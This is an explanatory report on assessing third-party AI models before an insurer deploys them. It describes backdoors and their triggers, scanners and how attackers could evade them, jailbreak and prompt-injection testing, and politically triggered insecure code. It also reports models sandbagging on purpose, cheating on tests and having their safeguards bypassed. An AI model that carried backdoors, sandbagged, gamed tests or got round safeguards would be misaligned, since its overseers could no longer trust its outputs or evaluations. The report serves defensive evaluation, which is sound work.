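Suppose the riskiest of 100 test claims has a 1 in 10⁷ chance of making the agent approve a payment it should refuse, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁵ chance. The exponent fell from 7 to 5 when the number of claims rose tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by the same factor, it will be about 3.6 for 10,000 claims, 2.6 for 100,000 and 1.8 for a million. The riskiest request in a million, which is 20 days of work for the claims agent, would then have about a 1.5% chance of causing the fault. (A real forecast would fit the line to many of the riskiest claims rather than to two points.)

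The insurer can measure a probability of 1 in 10⁷ without making ten million attempts. It can multiply the model's next-token probabilities along a particular sentence to get the chance that the model would write it. The insurer has these probabilities for the claims model but may not have them for the coding agent. The calculation is also harder when a model reasons at length before it acts, because many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same bad payment. The insurer would then have to estimate the probability by running the request many times, which would undo most of the reduction in attempts.

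Jones and colleagues forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested. The insurer could use the same method to forecast behaviour across up to a million requests from 1,000 tests. A forecast of high risk would be a useful warning, but a forecast of low risk deserves less trust because it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data.

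OpenAI has since tried to estimate how a new model will behave in use by replaying past conversations through it before release, with identifying details removed, and looking for misbehaviour in the responses (*Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, 2025). The insurer could do the same with last month's claims. Real requests also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and some models behave better when they notice such clues.

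### When real requests differ from the tests

The 3/n bound and the forecast both depend on future requests resembling the tests. Last year's claims are a fair sample of next month's ordinary claims, but they won't include a new kind of storm damage or a fraud that nobody has tried yet.

A backdoor violates the assumption completely. Suppose the claims model approves any claim that contains a certain string of 12 letters. No honest customer will ever type it, so testing the model on 150,000 old claims, or even 150 million, would not trigger the backdoor. There are 26¹² such strings, about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, and trying them all at a million a second would take some 3,000 years. Jones and colleagues' method wouldn't help either, because the elicitation probability could be practically zero for every test claim and 100% for one with the trigger, with no values in between.

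An ordinary word can be just as dangerous when it is used as a trigger. If the trigger is the name of a small town that appears in one claim in 100,000, a test on 150,000 past claims has a 78% chance of including it at least once. But one odd payment among 150,000 is easy to dismiss, and the failure rate looks harmless. A fraudster who knows the trigger could then send 200 claims naming that town in a morning. The failure rate from the test would no longer apply, because it depended on how rarely the town appeared in honest customers' claims.

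The insurer can do better by varying details of a claim that should not affect the payment. It changes the town, the customer's surname, the repair firm or the language of the covering letter, and checks whether the payment changes. This finds only triggers that somebody thought to try. The next section covers searching a model's weights for unknown triggers.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

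The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect." A year earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had reported a possible example in DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model released in January 2025.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The researchers gave the model these tasks while varying its standing instructions, adding customer descriptions irrelevant to the programming, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

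Another language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the programs as a check, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

When the prompt contained no sensitive words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When its instructions said the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, it did so 27.2% of the time, a 43% relative increase. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 sometimes refused after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

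The individual figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Each combination produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and with 121 combinations you would expect three or four such gaps even in an unbiased model. CrowdStrike reports that several effects were statistically significant but doesn't describe any correction for the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is more persuasive than any one figure, because chance would not explain why the effects cluster around topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, or why the results largely carried over to a second model.

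That second model is the more relevant one for an enterprise that deploys derivatives. It was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and its bias was often more extreme than R1's. An enterprise that had recorded only that the weights originally came from Meta would have had no reason to test for this bias.

Accounts of the cause differ. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, raises the possibility that DeepSeek did this deliberately. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's views may have given certain words negative associations that then affected the code it wrote, much as narrow fine-tuning can cause broader misconduct. CrowdStrike says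 it lacks the information to determine the cause, and its experiment could not have done so because deliberate and accidental bias would produce the same code. The insurer would need to fix or avoid the fault in either case.

R1 is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's current ones, but the test design is still worth copying. The insurer could give its coding agent the same tasks while changing only the company's name and location in the instructions. It would need about 400 programs for each version of the instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. Writing 400 tasks would be better than running 50 tasks eight times each, because repeated answers to one task tend to have the same flaws.

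### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Few enterprises can test a large model as thoroughly as the US government's evaluation centre at NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The report's method is as useful to an enterprise as its conclusions.

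CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose the 8-bit copy because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. Before trusting its own results, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression or a wrong setting hadn't degraded the model's performance. The insurer can run the same check on any score its vendor supplies.

| Test | What the model had to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
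|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported problems in real software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (public) | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

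GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Public questions can leak into training data, and CAISI created PortBench partly to avoid this. The tasks also differ, so leakage may not fully explain why the gap was larger on the private test. But an enterprise looking only at the public test would have thought the two models were close. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, while CAISI found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on its private test. The insurer can also use its own claims as a private test, and it should keep them private so that they don't leak into training data.

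CAISI also tested whether planted text could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. In a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, it tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective one for each situation and measured how often that attack succeeded on separate cases. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. An insurer that tests its agent only with publicly known attacks could therefore get a perfect score and still learn little about how well the agent would resist a determined fraudster.

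GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests about cyberattacks that CAISI sent it, even when CAISI used published tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step with tools. Those tasks did not sound malicious, which may explain some of the difference. The insurer can't assume that a model that refuses to forge an invoice when asked in a chat will also refuse when a missing invoice is the only thing preventing it from closing a file.

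Such results go out of date quickly. In July, the US and UK institutes jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to NIST. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA. Both versions used the same base model, and the gain came from further training. CAISI's latest evaluation of an open-weight model, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable one so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An enterprise that had approved GLM-5.2 based on CAISI's July report would have had to start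 its assessment again.

Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October and found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, but repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same work. A claims agent could get an excellent score by copying the figure from a settlement letter that someone forgot to remove from the test file, yet be useless on a new claim. Someone should read a sample of the successful runs as well as the failures.

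### Drawing out hidden skills

When the insurer tests whether the claims model can forge an invoice, a low score may mean only that the test was poor. The prompt may be weak. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that did little more than specify the answer format, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The model may also lack tools. A model that writes a clumsy invoice from memory might produce a convincing one with a company register and a document editor. Or the model may hold back, either because its developer trained it to refuse or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

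Fine-tuning a copy of the model is the best way found so far to get past these obstacles. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough to recover it fully. Training on one skill could also unlock others, including some behind different passwords. When the researchers had no examples and could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked, though less dependably.

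Hofstätter and colleagues made the skills harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by hiding them with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on certain topics. Clever prompting still revealed the hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests, but only fine-tuning did so in a programming task.

In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not detect sandbagging from outputs alone when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes also improved the other models, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

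That ambiguity matters less to the insurer than it did to AISI's team, because the insurer wants to know what the model can do and doesn't need to prove a motive. It does need to tell whether the examples drew out a skill or taught it, and the number of examples is a guide. If forgeries become convincing after twenty sample invoices, most of the skill was already there, but if it takes twenty thousand, nobody could tell which had happened. In all three studies, the researchers themselves had hidden the skills, and skills that a model learned to hide in some other way might be harder to draw out.

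Casper and colleagues consider tests of modified versions necessary for open-weight models generally, because testing only the published version doesn't show how the model could behave after users change it.

An enterprise's access to the model determines which of these methods it can use. Improving the prompts and tools requires only black-box access. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a hosted fine-tuning service that accepts examples of the unwanted task, and many providers would refuse them. Reinforcement learning requires the same access plus an automatic way to score attempts. So the insurer can do little more to test its coding agent than prompt it well, give it a wide range of tools and ask the provider for results from a version with the safeguards switched off. CAISI had such versions of the closed models for its capability tests.

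With the claims model, the insurer can go much further if the licence allows it. An engineer can copy the weights to an isolated machine, fine-tune the copy on a couple of dozen fake invoices, test it with the full set of tools and then delete it. Repeating this with the public base model would show whether any skill at forgery came from the base or from the vendor. If the copy forges invoices well, the insurer should stop counting the original's clumsy attempts as protection and think hard before giving the agent a tool that creates documents. The test doesn't show how often the original would forge an invoice unprompted.

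## Examining the weights for hidden behaviour

Tests on old claims won't reveal a backdoor in the claims model if none of those claims contains the trigger. But training stores a backdoor in the weights, so someone who holds the weights can look for traces of it without knowing the trigger. Markovic reports that the researchers who cheaply backdoored a small open model in 2026 believe almost nothing companies normally run would have detected the backdoor.

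The insurer can examine its claims model because it has the files, and it should scan the exact copy it will run. Only the provider, or an outside auditor with white-box access, can examine the model behind the coding agent.

### Subtracting the parent's weights

The simplest method starts with the subtraction the insurer used to check its model's ancestry. An engineer downloads the signed base model and subtracts its weights from the claims model's, table by table. The difference contains everything the vendor changed, including any backdoor it added. Reading both models from disk at 500 megabytes a second takes about two minutes, and the arithmetic needs no special hardware.

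The engineer can then compare the difference with the vendor's account of the training. If the vendor says it trained only the last ten layers but the third layer has also changed, the insurer can ask the vendor to explain why. The table that turns tokens into numbers can be especially informative because, in some training set-ups, a token's row changes only if that token appeared in the training data. If the row for an odd string has changed a lot, the insurer can test how the model responds to that string.

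Subtraction has no detection rate, because it only produces a list of changes, which an engineer must then interpret. A legitimate fine-tune also changes billions of weights. Harabor, Ye and colleagues raise this problem in *Ghost Hunt* for "abliterated" models, whose refusals someone has removed. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and all of them differ from their originals, so a difference alone doesn't show whether someone also added a backdoor. Like the side-by-side tests, subtraction can't find a backdoor that was already in the base model.

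### Scanning adapters

An adapter changes the base model in a much more regular way, which makes automatic scanning easier. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues built a scanner that never runs the model (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026). They reasoned that a backdoor is usually a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so training one into an adapter should concentrate the adapter's changes in fewer directions than ordinary training does.

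The scanner splits an adapter's change to a table, BA, into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, σ. One useful statistic is the strongest direction's share of the total:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

The largest strength makes up 25% of the total when four directions have strengths of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and 62.5% when they have strengths of 5, 1, 1 and 1. The scanner calculates this share and four other statistics for each of four tables in one late layer. A simple statistical model then turns the 20 numbers into a score.

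The scanner made no mistakes on new adapters for three small models, but the test was fairly easy. The backdoors were triggered by a rare token or an ordinary phrase, as were those in the scanner's training examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know about the scanner, and they warn that one who did might spread the change more evenly across directions.

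The most informative statistic differed between model families, so each family needs its own scanner. The researchers trained each scanner on 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. The insurer would need a similar collection for its own base model, and building it would cost far more than scanning one adapter afterwards. If the vendor had already merged its adapter into the base, the insurer could approximate the adapter's weight update, BA, by subtracting the original base weights from the merged weights.

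Security companies are starting to work on this too. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. (LoRA is the common low-rank type of adapter.) Before relying on any such scan, the insurer should ask how often it flags clean adapters made for the insurer's own base model.

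*LoRAScan* (2026) instead monitors an adapter while it is in use. It selects about 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model, then rejects any input that causes an unusually concentrated spike of activity there. This could stop a trigger the first time somebody uses it. Merging an adapter into the base model can dilute the signs of a backdoor, so the insurer should ask the vendor to deliver the adapter as a separate file.

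### Reconstructing the trigger

Finding the trigger itself would be much more useful than a suspicious score, but nobody can try every possibility. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ three-token triggers alone. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by exploiting the model's memory. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

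1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model fills in what a user might write, often repeating training examples from memory. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each short fragment before a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs sharply from its usual answer. A weighted sum of the three measurements ranks the fragments, and the scanner keeps the best ten.
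4. It tries those ten on further questions. If one of them makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. For models that might write insecure code, it flags any fragment that at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the models trained to write insecure code, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore such inexact triggers.

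The insurer would have to adapt the last step. A claims model that approves any claim mentioning a certain town might still write a different letter to each customer, so checking for identical answers would miss it. The insurer could instead insert each of the ten fragments into 50 settled claims and see whether the payments change.

This approach is poorly suited to some backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A trigger can also be a topic or tone with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The experiment used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's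 full procedure, so it shows a weakness in the scanner's first step but doesn't measure its failure rate.

Another difficult case is a backdoor that needs two phrases at once, one in the standing instructions and one in the user's message. A scanner that tried either phrase alone would detect nothing unusual. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers tests on models with this kind of backdoor.

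Microsoft's largest test model had 14 billion weights, the same number as the claims model. Tests on much larger models are expensive because someone has to put backdoors into the models first. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon writes that the trading firm Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours putting backdoors into three models with 671 billion weights each for a public puzzle.

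### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. Their simplest tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of that activity trained to tell two situations apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes could detect when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe gives a random prompt containing the backdoor's trigger a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on generic pairs of questions that contained no information about the trigger.

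A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it can warn the insurer only once a trigger arrives. It may also fail on a different model family or on a backdoor trained to evade it. Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the claims agent's requests, handlers would have to check 500 harmless requests every day.

A more ambitious tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that re-expresses the model's activity as a small number of active "features", some of which people can interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers also knew the trigger, which the insurer would not.

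Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem closer to the insurer's, in which the investigator knows what bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes. The method could recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, from models with toy backdoors. It failed in more realistic models, so the insurer can't yet rely on it to find what would make its agent approve a fraudulent claim.

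The table gives the main published results, along with what the insurer would need in order to use each method.

| Method | Access and cost | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter scan (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapter weights; about 500 example adapters for each model family | Adapters for three models with 2–3 billion weights | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
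| Trigger reconstruction, fixed response (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | All model files; running the model many times, with no training | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Trigger reconstruction, insecure code (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | As above, plus a program that checks code for flaws | Two model types, with about 4 and 8 billion weights | 5 of 6 | Not measured |
| Linear probe (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*) | Internal activity during use; very little computing | Deliberately backdoored models | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the threshold |
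| Sparse autoencoder (*LLM Forensics*) | Internal activity; training extra networks for many parts of the model | 1 and 8 billion weights | Near-perfect separation of prompts, with the trigger known | Very few, with the trigger known |

### Why most flagged models could be clean

Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidate models has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

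90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%.

The insurer would be wrong about 96% of the time if it accused the vendor of every flagged model. The scan is still useful, because a flagged model is about 43 times as likely to have a backdoor as a model picked at random. For a model that passes, the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800, if real backdoors resemble the ones used to test the scanner.

The false-alarm rate matters most here. If it were 0.1% instead of 2%, about 47% of flagged models would have a backdoor. But researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show that a scanner's rate is below 0.1%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean tests. Microsoft's result on 13 clean models is compatible with a rate as high as 21%. One of those 13 was nearly flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

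Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored, and 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. The share probably varies with a model's history. Casper and colleagues note that harmful behaviour is easier to introduce when many parties modify and redistribute a model. If the insurer had reason to think that 1 in 20 models from an anonymous uploader had a backdoor, it could expect 70% of that uploader's flagged models to have one, at the original error rates.

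The insurer should therefore seek a different kind of evidence before acting on a flag. A reconstructed trigger is easy to test, because an engineer can put it into real claims and see how the model responds. An adapter scan gives only a score, so the next step might be to ask the vendor for its training data or run a trigger search. Running a similar scanner would help less, since it could easily make the same mistake.

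### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners may not solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no practical method can detect. One of their results covers people who can only query the model, and another covers people who can also see inside it.

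The black-box result is that, if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can make a backdoored version of any machine learning model that nobody could tell from the original by querying it. Finding even one input on which the two differ would take an impractical amount of computing, so more testing can't solve the problem. The result doesn't cover someone who can read the weights.

The white-box result does cover such a person, even one who also has the training data. Let D be any detection program that runs in a practical amount of time. (Formally, its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography.) Then

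|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)| ≤ ε(λ),

where ε(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c. In other words, the scanner's detection rate is practically equal to its false-alarm rate. If it flags 90% of the backdoored models, it also flags 90% of the clean ones, so a flag tells the insurer nothing.

This second result holds under much narrower conditions. It applies to certain training methods that keep a layer of randomly chosen numbers fixed and train only what comes after it. The trainer must control the random choices, and a standard cryptographic assumption must hold. Both results are stated for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Developers of language models normally train almost all the weights, so the white-box theorem does not directly apply to the claims model. The theorem also proves only that such backdoors can exist, not how common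 they are or whether scanners can find cruder ones.

Kaneko (2026) later argued in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this kind of protection isn't available to an attacker who teaches the model a trigger rule only through labelled training examples. The attack fails unless the model can learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could then learn the same rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both the attacker's model and the defender could learn a simple secret rule, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one.

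The insurer can't make much practical use of this, because Kaneko assumes the defender already has enough examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. The insurer has none and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights, which Kaneko notes other researchers have done. So the insurer has good reason to scan for ordinary backdoors, but it should not treat a clean scan as proof that a skilled and malicious vendor hasn't hidden one.

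### Removing or containing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan later proved that it is possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it when a task's correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Suppose a model should charge 3 euros per kilogram, but a backdoor makes it charge nothing for a parcel of exactly 17 kilograms. To price that parcel, the enterprise can pick a random weight, say 240 kilograms, and ask the model for the prices of 257 and 240 kilograms. Subtracting the second answer, 720 euros, from the first, 771 euros, gives the right price of 51 euros. The enterprise doesn't need to know that 17 is the trigger, because the model never receives it.

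Claims handling has no such formula, but the insurer could borrow the idea by having separate software reduce each file to fixed fields, such as the date, the type of damage and the repair cost. A strange string hidden in a covering letter would then not reach the claims model. A town name would still get through if there were a field for it, and the model would lose details that an honest customer wanted it to consider.

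Other methods try to change the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Harabor and colleagues had less success with steering, which pushes the internal activity in a chosen direction while the model runs. Across 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, a direction based on six generic questions worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage steering did to a model's written answers.

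After any such removal, the insurer would have to repeat its ordinary tests on the altered model, and without knowing the trigger it couldn't be sure the backdoor was gone. It could more reliably avoid anything the vendor added by fine-tuning the signed base model itself.

Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider set of defences. The insurer already has some of the others: the shared daily budget and the limits on what the agent can read and send. These restrict what a backdoor could do, even if a scan misses it.

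## Approving the model, setting its permissions and handling changes

Once the insurer has evidence about both models, it has to decide what each agent may do. It should approve one version of a model for one agent with a fixed set of permissions, and reconsider the approval if any of these changes. Approving a model in general would not help much, because the same model can be good enough to draft letters for handlers and still too risky to use for paying claims.

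### From evidence to permissions

The first table covers the claims agent and supposes that every check went well. Each row's permissions add to those of the rows above.

| Evidence | What it supports | What stays unknown | Reasonable permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the vendor's signature covers every file, and the digests match | These are the files the vendor released | Whether the model was sound when the vendor signed it | Run on an isolated machine with old claims |
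| Lineage: subtracting the named base leaves only a small difference | Warnings about that base apply to this model | Which models wrote the training letters | Nothing extra, but the insurer can act on news about the base |
| Supplier evidence: the vendor warrants its data sources and supplies test results for these exact files | The vendor has committed itself to specific facts | Whether those facts are true | Read live claim files and draft decisions for handlers |
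| Behaviour: no failures in 150,000 tests scored by a program or 3,000 letters read by handlers | Common faults are probably absent | Hidden triggers, new kinds of fraud, rare faults in letters | Pay up to 500 euros a claim within the daily budget, and send letters unless the file holds an investigator's notes |
| Weights: a scan of the exact copy found nothing | A crude backdoor is less likely | Backdoors that the scanner cannot detect | Keep these permissions without raising the limits |

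The insurer has much less evidence about its coding agent, so it relies more on people checking the agent's work.

| Evidence | What it supports | What stays unknown | Reasonable permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the service returns the expected model name, and its answers resemble earlier ones | The model has probably not changed much | Which model actually answers | Work on a copy of the code that contains no passwords or customer data |
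| Lineage: the provider names the base model in writing | The insurer knows which warnings to follow | Whether the answer is true | Nothing extra |
| Supplier evidence: a system card and a summary of an outside audit | The model did well in the configuration the auditor tested | Whether the insurer gets that configuration | Read the insurer's ordinary programs |
| Behaviour: good results on the insurer's private programming tasks | The agent is useful and its common faults are known | Rare faults, and behaviour after the next update | Propose changes for a programmer to review |
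| Weights: none | Nothing | Everything that outside tests cannot reveal | No access to live systems, and no right to approve its own changes |

Another insurer could reasonably set different limits, but the order of the rows matters. For example, if the insurer later loads different files, its 150,000 tests were of a model it no longer runs.

Evidence about the model helps the insurer decide whether the agent should pay claims at all. It is a poor guide to the size of the daily budget, which depends on the largest loss the insurer can bear and how long a fault could go unnoticed:

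daily budget = bearable loss ÷ days to notice.

Suppose the insurer could bear a loss of 250,000 euros, and handlers who recheck a sample of payments would notice a serious fault within five days. The budget could then be 50,000 euros a day. If they took 20 days to notice, it should be 12,500 euros a day. Rechecking payments sooner would raise the budget, but further tests of the model would not.

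### The approved-model register

The insurer needs a register of these decisions that its other systems can query. The entry for the claims model holds the digest of the vendor's signed file list, which covers the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. It also lists the parent model, the agent, its permissions, the evidence and its date, the person responsible, and a substitute. The coding model's entry has no digest, so it gives the provider, the dated version and the date the provider will retire it.

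*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an agent's model along with other things that affect its behaviour, such as its memory, the sources it retrieves documents from and its right to create further agents. The paper gives each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. An agent that loses its access therefore keeps its record, which investigators may need later.

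A register has no effect until a system enforces it. The insurer's program that loads the claims model should compute the digest of the whole release and look it up in the register. Only a release with an active entry gets the permissions listed in that entry, and a release that the insurer cannot trace to its vendor does not run.

An ordinary identity service could easily miss a change of model. SPIRE, the main software for issuing SPIFFE certificates, can check the digest of an agent's container, the package that holds its software. The digest covers the model's weights if they are inside the container. But if an engineer keeps the 28 gigabytes of weights on a separate disk to save space, SPIRE would issue the same certificate even after someone replaced them.

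### Putting the model into the agent's identity

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model (the trained weights) from an agent (a model set up with particular instructions, tools and credentials). It finds that current systems authenticate a certificate, token or signed description, but not the weights that produce the agent's behaviour.

Three drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2026, none of them an adopted standard, approach this gap differently. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes an optional field for the name and version of an agent's main model. If that model changes, whoever vouches for the agent must issue fresh evidence before the agent can get more tokens. McGuinness acknowledges that the authorisation server cannot tell whether anyone has broken this rule, and that existing tokens still name the old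 model until they expire. The agent may also send some requests to a fallback model without changing the field.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) adds a digest of the model's weights and architecture to the token. In one example, a company's agent has to prove its model's digest before it can use a protected service. When a provider keeps the weights private, the token has only a model name, which the service checks against the provider's statement. This version of the draft was due to expire in August 2026.

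*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, among others, treats the agent as a running program that calls a separate language model. The identifier belongs to the program rather than the model. However, the service that issues the program's credentials can first check the integrity of its software and its supply-chain records, and the insurer could include the model's digest in that check.

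Most of the products are built around agents rather than models. The beta agent record in Microsoft's Entra, a widely used identity system, has no property for the model, although an administrator could put one in a tag or a custom attribute. Microsoft also lets organisations choose some of the information that goes into an agent's access tokens. The A2A agent card, which an agent publishes so that other agents can find it, has fields for a name, provider, version and skills but none for a model, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a registry with record types for agents, tool servers and skills, plus a custom type that could describe a model. Administrators can withdraw a record so that builders no longer find it, according to AWS, but that is different from stopping an agent that already uses the model. The software company Boomi is an exception,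 because its agent registry has a field for each agent's language models, according to Boomi's *AiAgentVersion*.

The insurer can build the missing link between the model and the agent's payment rights itself. The loader passes the model's digest to the identity service, which puts it in the agent's certificate. The authorisation server copies the digest into each token, and the service that decides on payments checks that the register still lists it for the claims agent. When the model changes, the digest no longer matches and the payment rights lapse without anyone having to remove them.

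Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter design that puts a digest of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the whole identity. But every update then creates what looks like a new agent, which makes the logs harder to follow. The insurer would do better to keep one name for the claims agent and let only its permissions lapse when the model changes.

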